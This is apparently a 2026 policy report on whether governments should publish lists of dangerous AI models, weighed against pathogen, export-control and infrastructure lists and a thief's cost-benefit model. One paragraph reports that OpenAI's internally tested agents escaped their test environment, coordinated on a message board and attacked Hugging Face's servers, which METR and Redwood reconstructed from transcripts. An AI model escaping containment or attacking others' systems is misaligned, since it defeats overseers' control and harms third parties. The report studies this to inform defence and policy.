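A small manufacturer could act on this report, but not on a list that gave only the name "Claude Mythos Preview". The report describes the kind of network at risk, which the manufacturer may recognize as its own, and recommends measures that cost little compared with an attack. Because the testers had nothing to sell, a technician could also persuade a sceptical manager more easily with the report than with a developer's launch announcement.

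If UK AISI had withheld the name, most of the advice would have been just as good, since a firm should install its updates whichever model is likely to attack it. The name helped readers judge how much time remained. Readers who knew the model was Mythos Preview could find out that few people had access to it, so criminals probably could not use it yet. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI was about to release, had completed the same attack once. Together, the two reports showed that an ability confined to a restricted American model in April would be available to everyone, in weaker form, about three months later. That interval may be the most valuable thing a defender can learn from the reports, and readers can work it out only if the testers name both models and say when they tested them.

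Names help less when nobody outside the company has heard of the attacking model. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and gained access to servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Even if a government had published the models' names in June, Hugging Face would not have known what to expect. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI published a technical report six weeks after the incident, on the same day that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis. METR and Redwood used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and how some 700 of them had joined the attack. Other companies could use that account to look for similar behaviour on their own systems.

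The American government has been less forthcoming with its own results. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that the developers had not released (Fortune, 2026), but defenders cannot act on a count of evaluations. Days after President Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (Tech Policy Press). CAISI still put its name to the Kimi K3 report in July, so the instruction was either narrower than the account suggests or short-lived. An American agency may find it easier to publish bad news about a Chinese model than about an American one.

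### Can voters and legislators judge the regulator?

Officials who decide which models are dangerous can be too lax or too strict, or favour their friends. Voters and legislators can correct them only if they know what the officials are doing. Few voters will read a test protocol, but they depend on journalists, researchers and rival politicians who will. Lack of this accountability has been the main complaint against the American framework, whose critics come from very different political camps.

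The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually suspicious of regulation, argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. A government evaluates models so that someone other than the developer can tell the public whether the developer's safety claims are sound. If outsiders don't know who the evaluators are, what they test for or what they found, they have to trust the White House and the companies. Cato adds that people will suspect favouritism whether officials approve a model or restrict one, as they did with Fable and Mythos. It accepts that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one.

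Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which generally wants stronger regulation, reaches much the same conclusion. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, compares AI with banking, arguing that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation and that savers need to know their banks meet strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the rules, but it is a problem for anyone who also wants the names published. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, keeps a list of "problem banks" and publishes their number and total assets. It withholds their names because depositors might rush to withdraw their money and ruin a bank that could have recovered. Americans hold their bank regulators to account mostly without knowing which banks are on the list.

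Outsiders have little idea what the rules on AI are. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) lists the definition of a covered frontier model among the unresolved matters. A source complained to Axios that the government is more or less telling companies that they know a new frontier model when they are making one. If even insiders find the definition vague, a small developer that never saw the framework can hardly know whether it applies. In a letter led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules, The Next Web reports.

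Published rules do not show whether officials follow them, so some critics also want figures on results. A Tech Policy Press article recommends yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with unclassified summaries for Congress. Legislators could then see if reviews were taking longer than the 30 days in the order, or if officials had never found a problem. The article also recommends prompt public notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. In practice such a notice would name the model, but only after officials had restricted it.

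An independent check could make up for some of what the public cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA helps set the standard and also applies it, while nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work for the government and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends that a civilian standards agency publish the qualifications for the "trusted partners" that get early access. The research centres could tell the NSA that its test was faulty without revealing any model's name to the public. But a government-funded laboratory may not reassure people who distrust the government as a whole.

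These critics want the definition, the procedure, the criteria for access and some account of results. None of them centres its case on a standing list of dangerous models. Most of the accountability argument therefore supports publishing criteria and totals, and someone could accept all of it and still want the names kept secret.

Names do help the public detect unequal treatment. Suppose officials announced that they had reviewed twelve models in a year, designated four of them and taken 20 days on average. These figures would look respectable even if all four came from one company that had quarrelled with the president, while a rival's equally capable model passed in three days. If the names were public, a researcher could compare the four designated models with the other eight on public tests and ask why a higher-scoring model had not been designated. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models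 had not already been known, the public could not have seen that the government treated the two companies differently in June. A congressional committee with access to the secret records could make the same comparison, but voters would have to trust the committee.

The case for names is also stronger for models that the developer has not announced. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says that if companies were building or testing potentially harmful capabilities that governments then used, "we wouldn't know". A published total could reveal that such models existed, but only a name, or a description that identified the model, would let anyone ask the right company about it.

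### The White House's reply and the lawsuit

For most of the summer the administration offered little in defence of its secrecy. In August an official said that if documents are unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House was worried about national security, wanted to avoid outside criticism or had some other motive. In September an official told Axios only that the White House was still working with industry to carry out the framework. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

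On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release documents to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. In its complaint, the group asks for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and trusted partners, and the legal authority for the programme. It also asks for records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which the government and AI companies share information about software flaws. The group says it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also does not ask for a list of designated models, although some of the records might identify them.

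Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value if they came late. New models appear every few weeks or months, so by the time a normal lawsuit ended, officials would have applied the unseen rules to several more. The memorandum also lists people who had to make decisions in the meantime. California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and Congress had to decide whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on. Investors were committing money under rules they could not read. All of these people needed to know the procedure and its legal basis, and a list of models alone would not have helped many of them much.

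The government responded faster than is usual in such cases, but with little substance. The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the 132 pages released in mid-September revealed almost nothing. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the Office of the National Cyber Director refused on October 30 to produce the key documents.

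The fullest account of that refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The article, from a small news site, summarizes the government's letter and its index of the withheld documents. The government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31, and another is a draft executive order that covers the legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of this by November 6.

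The government finally gave its reasons in the letter. It says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects the records, and that the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. It also claims the privileges that protect legal advice and internal deliberation. The argument about partners has some merit, because a list of everyone who holds an unreleased model could help a thief choose where to break in. The argument about the framework looks weaker. The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, and in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or parts of it may be classified, but they also say they cannot separate out any part of its seven pages for release.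 A judge can read the document in private and decide whether that is true.

The index, a list of documents that the government refused to release, is the closest the government has come to confirming that it has treated any model as covered. It describes the messages about trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17, as concerning access to "a covered model". The earliest message could concern either company's model, because OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 also returned in June to a limited set of trusted partners before its general release. The officials who wrote the index may also have applied the word "covered" only in hindsight.

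## What do official lists of pathogens, export-controlled goods and critical infrastructure reveal?

American officials have refused to release any of the 60 pages they hold on the AI framework, but the government does publish some sensitive lists. It names the pathogens it considers most dangerous, though not the laboratories that hold them. It also publishes technical descriptions of the goods that companies need permission to export, and the names of foreign buyers it distrusts. It keeps secret its list of the infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. Officials mostly publish information that people need to obey the law, when they cannot contact those people individually, and withhold information that would mainly help an attacker choose a target.

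### Public pathogens, secret laboratories

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial culture collection. He used a false letterhead, and the supplier sent the vials to his home. No law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering officials to list dangerous biological agents and control their transfer (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that designed the controls.

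The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the secretary of health to list every pathogen and toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. These are called select agents. The secretary must consult scientific experts and consider how each agent affects people, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The secretary must also review and republish the list at least every two years. The secretary of agriculture keeps a parallel list for animal and plant diseases.

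Officials also revise the list in public. They took comments on a proposal before issuing the rule that removed African horse sickness virus and three species of *Brucella* bacteria in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2024).

The government could hardly keep the list of select agents secret, because a laboratory that holds one has to register, secure its premises and submit its staff to FBI checks. A hospital or culture collection cannot comply unless it knows which agents are listed, and officials do not know in advance everyone who might hold one.

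Once a laboratory registers, the government knows who it is, and the law restricts what agencies can disclose about it. A national database records each registered holder's name, location and agents. The statute forbids federal agencies to release the database in response to a freedom of information request. The same ban covers other registration records that identify a particular holder or link it to an agent, details of a site's security measures, and individual reports of thefts, losses and accidental releases. Inspection reports have weaker protection, because the agency can withhold the parts that identify the holder or its agents only if it decides that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

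But the same subsection does not authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, and it leaves their duty to disclose statistics unchanged. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, therefore publishes a fairly detailed annual report. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered organizations, 36 percent of them academic and 17 percent commercial. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. Laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts, and officials revoked no registrations. A critic who doesn't know where any of the laboratories are could still use these figures to argue that the programme is too lenient.

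An outsider can still identify many holders. Scientists who study anthrax publish papers under their institutions' names, and the statute restricts federal agencies but does not stop a university from describing its own work. Morse's article names the US Army's research institute at Fort Detrick. However, someone who wanted a complete, current list would have to assemble it from scattered sources, and would still not know which laboratories had kept their stocks or how they guarded them.

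The programme's list also grew too broad. The original rules applied the same controls to every agent, although some would be far more useful as weapons than others. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it into levels. The next year President Obama ordered officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, and a federal panel chose 13 for "Tier 1", which carries stricter security rules. The European Commission could divide its list in the same way. The panel used information from the intelligence agencies, but the government published the names, so a public designation can rest partly on secret evidence.

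### What happened to research on listed pathogens

Scientists worried that the controls would drive people away from research the country needed. Dias and colleagues (2010) tested this by comparing publications on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, when the rules became much stricter. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the programme, as a baseline.

Research funding and the number of papers on the two listed pathogens, anthrax and Ebola, rose after 2002, but each dollar produced fewer papers. Morse reports from the study that papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax, from 14 to 6 for Ebola and from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella*, which was not listed. The cost per paper therefore rose by a factor of about 5.7 for anthrax, 2.3 for Ebola and 1.5 for *Klebsiella*. If the *Klebsiella* increase reflects the whole general rise in research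 costs, the remaining increase was a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even these adjusted figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research scientists were doing or the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work. Universities had also begun to charge more of their researchers' salaries to grants. A sudden increase in funding after the 2001 anthrax letters may have had its own effect, since new laboratories spend money before they publish.

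The study found mixed effects on researchers. New scientists entered the field after 2002, but many did not stay. The work spread to more institutions, while international collaboration on anthrax declined. In a separate survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. Even so, 93.4 percent of investigators in a later survey said the government should regulate these agents.

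None of this measures the effect of publishing a pathogen's name. Anthrax and Ebola had been on a public list since the first one took effect in April 1997. The 2002 changes were to the duties attached to listing, such as registering possession and checking staff. Strict duties on an AI model could similarly make it harder for outside researchers to study, even if the government never published its name.

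A public list of pathogens has existed for decades without an obvious wave of thefts. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases, none of which involved a theft. Investigators confirmed that one of 3,412 transfers was lost in transit, and concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the package. But the government also guarded the laboratories and withheld their names, and nobody can say how much each measure contributed. The worst known case was probably an inside job. Investigators concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters had presumably come from a federal laboratory, where an employee could have found them without a list.

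### Describing goods and naming buyers

American export controls use two public lists. The Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology by their technical properties, while the Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people who may not receive certain American goods without a licence.

The Commerce Department maintains the control list under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and describes a type of product in enough detail for exporters to tell whether their products match. Entries for advanced chips, for example, rely partly on "total processing performance", which depends on how many operations a chip performs per second and the length of the numbers it handles. Exporters make the comparison first, so the list can cover products that officials have never heard of. The closest equivalent in AI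 regulation is the EU's public threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The government publishes the technical threshold but protects most information about individual transactions. The 2018 act generally prevents the release of licence applications and requests for official classifications, unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. A competitor can therefore read the rule that governs a company's chips without learning which customers it wanted to supply.

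A committee of officials from several departments decides which foreign parties to add to the Entity List. The Commerce Department publishes their names and addresses and the licences that exporters need to supply them. It usually gives a short reason but does not publish the intelligence behind the decision. It has to publish the names because thousands of exporters need to know whom to refuse. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, the Chinese AI developer now called Z.ai, for advancing China's military modernization through AI research. So the US government had publicly named an AI developer as a security concern well before CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model. The listing concerned the company's access to American goods and did not include an assessment of how dangerous any of its models was.

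In November 2026 the Commerce Department also publicly named countries where it thinks advanced chips are too likely to be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. The bureau also threatens to add foreign parties to the Entity List if they help others evade the rule. Naming five friendly countries has diplomatic drawbacks, but chip sellers could not have applied the rule without knowing which countries it covered.

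### The control on closed model weights

The United States briefly had a public rule about dangerous AI models on the Commerce Control List. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips.

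The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It excluded open-weight models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if its training had passed the threshold. Some closed models would therefore automatically drop out of the control whenever a developer released a stronger open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could then download something better.

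Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception to send controlled weights to most destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if certain foreign companies wanted to use their computers to train a model that the entry would cover.

This rule did not require the government to name any model. Exporters would have worked out for themselves whether their model weights met the definition, as they would for a chip. Outsiders could have made an informed guess about which models were covered from public estimates of training compute, but officials would not have confirmed it.

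The Commerce Department never enforced the entry. Companies were due to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department took another 18 months to formally rescind the rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

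In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it had rescinded it (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). GAO also decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

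The department finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091. So American export law no longer has a public entry for model weights.

While the entry was still in the regulations, the department used export-control law against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its June 2026 directive presumably rested on another power, because the department says it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. A published criterion is useful to the public only if officials apply it. A company that relied on this list to predict the government's actions would have been wrong twice, because officials ignored the entry they had published and then acted through an order to a single developer.

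### Secret lists of American infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society depends on, such as power grids, water supplies and payment networks. Section 9 of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to identify the infrastructure where a cyberattack would do the most damage. DHS and the agencies responsible for each sector update this list every year. According to DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* (2018), infrastructure qualifies if a cybersecurity incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national effects on public health or safety, the economy or national security.

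DHS publishes this definition but not the names on the list. Under the order, it confidentially notifies owners of the designation and the basis for it, and they can submit information and ask it to reconsider. A listed company therefore learns more about its own designation than Executive Order 14409 guarantees to an AI developer, who also has no formal way to contest a designation.

Secrecy causes few practical problems here, because DHS can contact each owner and nobody else has to act. It may also make owners more willing to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* notes that private companies own and operate much of the country's infrastructure and that federal programmes often depend on their willingness to invest in security and report incidents. The voluntary AI framework also needs cooperation, which may partly explain why officials have been so protective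 of its participants.

The Biden administration planned a newer list of "systemically important entities". CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* defines them as entities whose disruption could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition is wider than the one in section 9 because it covers disruption from floods and mechanical faults as well as cyberattacks. CISA would use the list to decide where to send federal help first.

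CISA was slow to compile the list. Federal News Network's *CISA establishing ‘systemically important entities’ office* reported that the agency was setting up an office and aimed to identify the first entities by the end of September that year. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities* later reported that the list was still in preparation, pending a risk assessment of all the sectors. CISA does not appear to have published any names, and the Trump administration ordered a review of the underlying memorandum in March 2025, so it is unclear whether anyone still uses the list.

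### Australia publishes the number and hides the names

Australia discloses more about its secret list. Under the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, the minister for home affairs can declare an especially important asset a "system of national significance". The government can then require the operator to prepare for cyberattacks, run exercises, look for vulnerabilities and send information about its systems to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The Department of Home Affairs lists these duties in *Protecting Australia's critical infrastructure* but says the minister makes the declarations privately to protect national security.

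Australia's government does announce how many systems it has declared and in which sectors. Public Spectrum's *Safeguarding data privacy in national infrastructure* reports that one round added 46 systems and brought the total to more than 200, in sectors such as energy, transport, finance, food and data storage. Australians can therefore ask whether the programme is growing too quickly or neglecting a sector, but they cannot check whether the minister has treated two similar companies differently.

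The secrecy applies to operators as well as officials. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protected information guidance material*, the fact that the minister has declared an asset is itself protected information, so a company cannot freely advertise its status. The American select agent law does not restrict laboratories in this way.

Australia has since moved toward protecting information based on what its disclosure would do, as well as the kind of document it is in. *Protected information*, a factsheet from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), explains that information is now protected if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security, economic or social stability, or the security of the asset. Confidential commercial information is also protected.

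Another part of the act applies a similar test to secret designation. Under section 51, in the version reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, the minister may privately declare an asset to be critical infrastructure only if the asset affects national security and public knowledge of that fact would itself create a risk to national security. The minister cannot infer the second condition from the first. An equivalent rule for AI would require officials to explain how publishing a model's name would cause harm, not just show that the model is dangerous.

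The Australian Department of Home Affairs also released a ministerial submission about these declarations in response to a freedom of information request, with the sensitive passages removed. Many paragraphs are blank, but readers can still see who received it, how officials described the confidentiality rules and that they planned a media release. The White House has refused to do the same for its AI framework.

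### The list that leaked in 2010

One secret infrastructure list became public against the US government's will. In February 2009 the State Department cabled its embassies to ask for help updating an inventory of foreign sites whose loss could seriously affect public health, the economy or security in the United States. It attached the previous year's version, compiled under the Critical Foreign Dependencies Initiative, and told diplomats that they were not being asked to consult the host governments.

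WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, released the cable in December 2010. The list covered installations in more than fifty countries, according to Rogers, a security scholar writing for openDemocracy. Some entries were obvious, such as the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping routes. Less obvious entries included a manganese mine in Gabon, an undersea cable landing in Fiji and a Danish manufacturer of smallpox vaccine, according to *The Hit List*, an article in the architecture magazine Domus.

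State Department spokesman P.J. Crowley said the leak gave groups like al-Qaida "a targeting list", according to *State*, an article from the Investigative Project on Terrorism, an advocacy group. A Pentagon spokesman called the release irresponsible and dangerous. But 6abc's *WikiLeaks reveals sites critical to US security* noted that some of the sites, including dams, border crossings and shipping lanes, were hardly secret.

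Nobody seems to have publicly traced an attack on any of these sites to the leak. This counts somewhat against the most alarming predictions, since the list has been public for almost 16 years. It does not show that the leak was harmless, because attackers rarely explain how they chose a target, and some owners may have improved their security after seeing their sites on the list. Most terrorists also want targets that the public will recognize, unlike a manganese mine.

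The cable's entries for obscure sites probably gave away the most. A terrorist would already have known that the Strait of Malacca mattered, but might never have guessed that Washington worried about a particular mine in Gabon. The sensitive fact was the American judgment that losing the mine would hurt, since the mine itself was no secret. An official list of AI models would also reveal a judgment. It would give away little about GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI has itself rated that model Critical, but it could direct an attacker to an unannounced model they did not know existed.

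### Naming the item or its holder

The US select agent list, which has publicly named lethal pathogens since 1997, is a poor precedent for naming dangerous AI models because many laboratories can hold the same pathogen. A model's name can identify its owner immediately, as "Claude Mythos 5.2" identifies Anthropic. Ebola virus, by contrast, is a Tier 1 agent, and 119 organizations had registered to hold at least one agent in that tier at the end of 2024. A thief who knew only that Ebola was on the list would therefore have up to 119 possible holders to consider in the United States.

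The select agent statute protects information about who holds which agent. A government cannot name a closed model without also identifying its holder. In this respect a closed model is more like a power station or a vaccine factory, whose name also identifies its owner, and governments usually keep lists of those facilities secret.

A model's name identifies a company rather than a place. Anthropic's model weights could be in any of several data centres, some of which may belong to other companies, and neither the model's name nor an official designation would show which. The select agent law separately protects a holder's identity and its location. Naming a closed model would reveal only the developer's identity, which the developer has usually advertised already.

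Naming smallpox does identify its holders. By international agreement, only two laboratories keep the virus, the CDC in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Russia. Both are well known, and smallpox is on the public American list, in Tier 1. Governments have decided to rely on guards and locked freezers, because hiding which laboratories have the virus would be impractical and would prevent other countries from checking on them. This arrangement shows that an item can be extremely dangerous, publicly listed and traceable to its holder without being stolen. But this requires strong physical security, and a few vials in a freezer are easier to guard than computer files that a company uses every day to serve its customers.

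The pathogen list is perhaps a better precedent for publishing a criterion than for publishing model names. It names *Yersinia pestis*, for example, so a laboratory can work out which of its stocks the law covers, but it does not identify particular vials. A public AI threshold similarly lets a developer check its own model against it. The EU threshold and the former ECCN 4E091 both worked this way, but the American cyber threshold is classified.

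None of these precedents shows that a government must publish model names to make its rules work. The Entity List has to be public because exporters need to know which buyers are restricted. But the duties for covered frontier models and for models with systemic risk fall mainly on developers, whom officials can contact directly, as bank regulators do with the banks on their secret problem list. A government would therefore need another reason to publish the names, such as warning the public or letting outsiders check for favouritism.

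### Is an open-weight model more like a pathogen?

An open-weight model is more like a pathogen, since thousands of people may have copies and the model's name does not reveal who they are. The name does identify the developer, but an attacker gains nothing by breaking into the developer's computers to steal weights that anyone can download, as is now the case with Kimi K3.

Open-weight models are particularly similar to pathogens that occur in nature. Morse notes that someone with microbiological training could isolate many select agents from natural sources, so controlling laboratory stocks gives limited protection and may create a false sense of security. Controls on the developer of an open-weight model are similarly limited once the weights have been released. The Commerce Department seems to have accepted this in 2025, when it left open-weight models out of ECCN 4E091.

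But obtaining a pathogen takes much more than knowing its name. Harris needed a false letterhead to get plague in 1995, and today's rules would make that considerably harder. Growing and spreading a pathogen also require skill. Knowing the name of an open-weight model is nearly enough to obtain it, because the files can be found with a search engine and copied perfectly, though running a large model requires expensive hardware.

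The government also has no practical way to impose duties on everyone who has a copy of a model. The select agent list is useful because holders of listed agents must register and secure their stocks. Officials could not register everyone who had downloaded Kimi K3, and most users would have no reason to come forward.

The table compares what each government publishes and whether a listed name leads to whoever holds the item.

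| List | Who decides | What is public | What is secret | Does the name identify the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | US health and agriculture secretaries | Pathogens and toxins, criteria, statistics | Registered holders, their locations and security measures | Usually not; smallpox is an exception |
| Commerce Control List | US Commerce Department | Technical descriptions and thresholds | Most information about licence applications | No; it describes types of goods |
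| Entity List | Committee of several US departments | Names, addresses and licence rules | The intelligence behind each listing | Yes; it names the foreign party itself |
| Section 9 list | US Department of Homeland Security | Definition and procedure | Names, except to the owners concerned | Yes |
| Systemically important entities | CISA | Definition and purpose | Names | Yes |
| Systems of national significance | Australian minister for home affairs | Duties, sectors and the total | Names | Usually |
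| Models with systemic risk | European Commission, or automatic entry by training compute | Criteria and threshold; the law also requires the names | Confidential business information | Yes for closed models; no for copies of open-weight models |
| Covered frontier models | Director of the US National Security Agency | General criterion | Threshold, names and test results | Yes for closed models; no for copies of open-weight models |

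## Would a public label help someone steal the model?

A public list of dangerous models would show thieves which companies have models worth stealing, but they could compile most of it themselves from launch announcements and system cards. An official label would help them mainly if it named a model its developer had kept quiet about.

### How a thief chooses a target

A calculating thief considers the value of the model (V), the chance of stealing it (p) and the cost of trying (C), which includes the risk of punishment. The thief will try if the expected gain, pV − C, is positive, and will prefer the target with the highest expected gain. A label matters only if it changes the thief's estimate of V, p or C enough to change the decision.

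A stolen model can be very valuable. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts. Someone who copied the weights would avoid that expense. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could also remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version.

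However, a stolen model loses value quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the cyber abilities of V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. A thief who took a year to steal Opus 4.5 would have ended up with roughly what anyone could download. AISI warns, though, that open-weight models may not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as fast.

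A theft's chance of success and its cost depend mostly on the developer's defences, and a thief learns nothing about those from a label that only names the model. The label therefore mainly affects V, by changing how good the thief believes the model is.

### A worked example

Suppose an official label is meant to identify the most capable model in existence, and officials sometimes get it wrong. They label a model with probability 0.9 if it is the most capable and with probability 0.1 if it is not. If a thief's belief that the model is the most capable was b before the label, Bayes' theorem gives the belief afterwards:

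0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

The label multiplies the thief's odds by nine. For a famous released model, the thief might start with a belief of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. The label raises the odds to 171 to 1 and the belief to 0.994. For an unreleased model known only from rumours, the thief might start with a belief of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. The label raises the odds to 9 to 4 and the belief to 0.692.

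To see when this would change the thief's decision, suppose the most capable model is worth $1 billion to the thief, any other frontier model is worth $200 million, and an attempt costs $50 million with a 10 percent chance of success.

| Situation | Famous model: belief | Famous model: expected gain | Unreleased model: belief | Unreleased model: expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | 0.95 | $46 million | 0.20 | −$14 million |
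| Officials label this model | 0.994 | $50 million | 0.692 | $25 million |
| Officials publish their decisions but do not label this model | 0.679 | $24 million | 0.027 | −$28 million |

The label barely changes a thief's incentive to attack the famous model, which was already worth attacking, but it makes the unreleased model worth attacking for the first time. The last row shows that a thief would learn more about the famous model if it were left off the list than if it were on it.

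The example assumes that the thief trusts the officials, knows how often they are wrong, and has already heard of the unreleased model. If the thief hasn't heard of it, the label would reveal that it exists, much as the leaked American infrastructure list drew attention to an obscure mine.

The most important assumption is that the label singles out one model. Suppose instead that officials publish a long list that is certain to include the most capable model and includes any other frontier model with probability 0.9. Finding the unreleased model on that list would raise the thief's belief that it is the most capable only from 0.20 to 0.217. An EU list of several dozen models would therefore help a thief very little in choosing among them, and the public would learn little from it for the same reason.

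The example also leaves out the state of the defences and any reasons officials publish for naming a model. If officials said they had named a model because its developer protected the weights poorly, they would raise the thief's estimate of p as well as V. Developers are careful about this kind of detail. Anthropic, for example, publishes a roadmap of its security goals with some passages removed, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

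Developers sometimes disclose their unreleased models themselves. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed Astra the same month. After announcements like these, a thief's belief would be far above 0.20, and an official label would add little.

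The figure of 0.20 fits models that developers do not discuss, some of which may be the most dangerous. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting internal models, argues that the most capable models probably operate "behind closed doors". They include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and versions that developers have trained to be as dangerous as possible to study them.

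### How well do developers guard the weights?

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND published what became the standard reference on protecting model weights. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. It also defines five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) restates:

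| Security level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professional opportunists, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable institutions, such as leading intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most of those institutions' top-priority operations, though even this is only a plausible claim |

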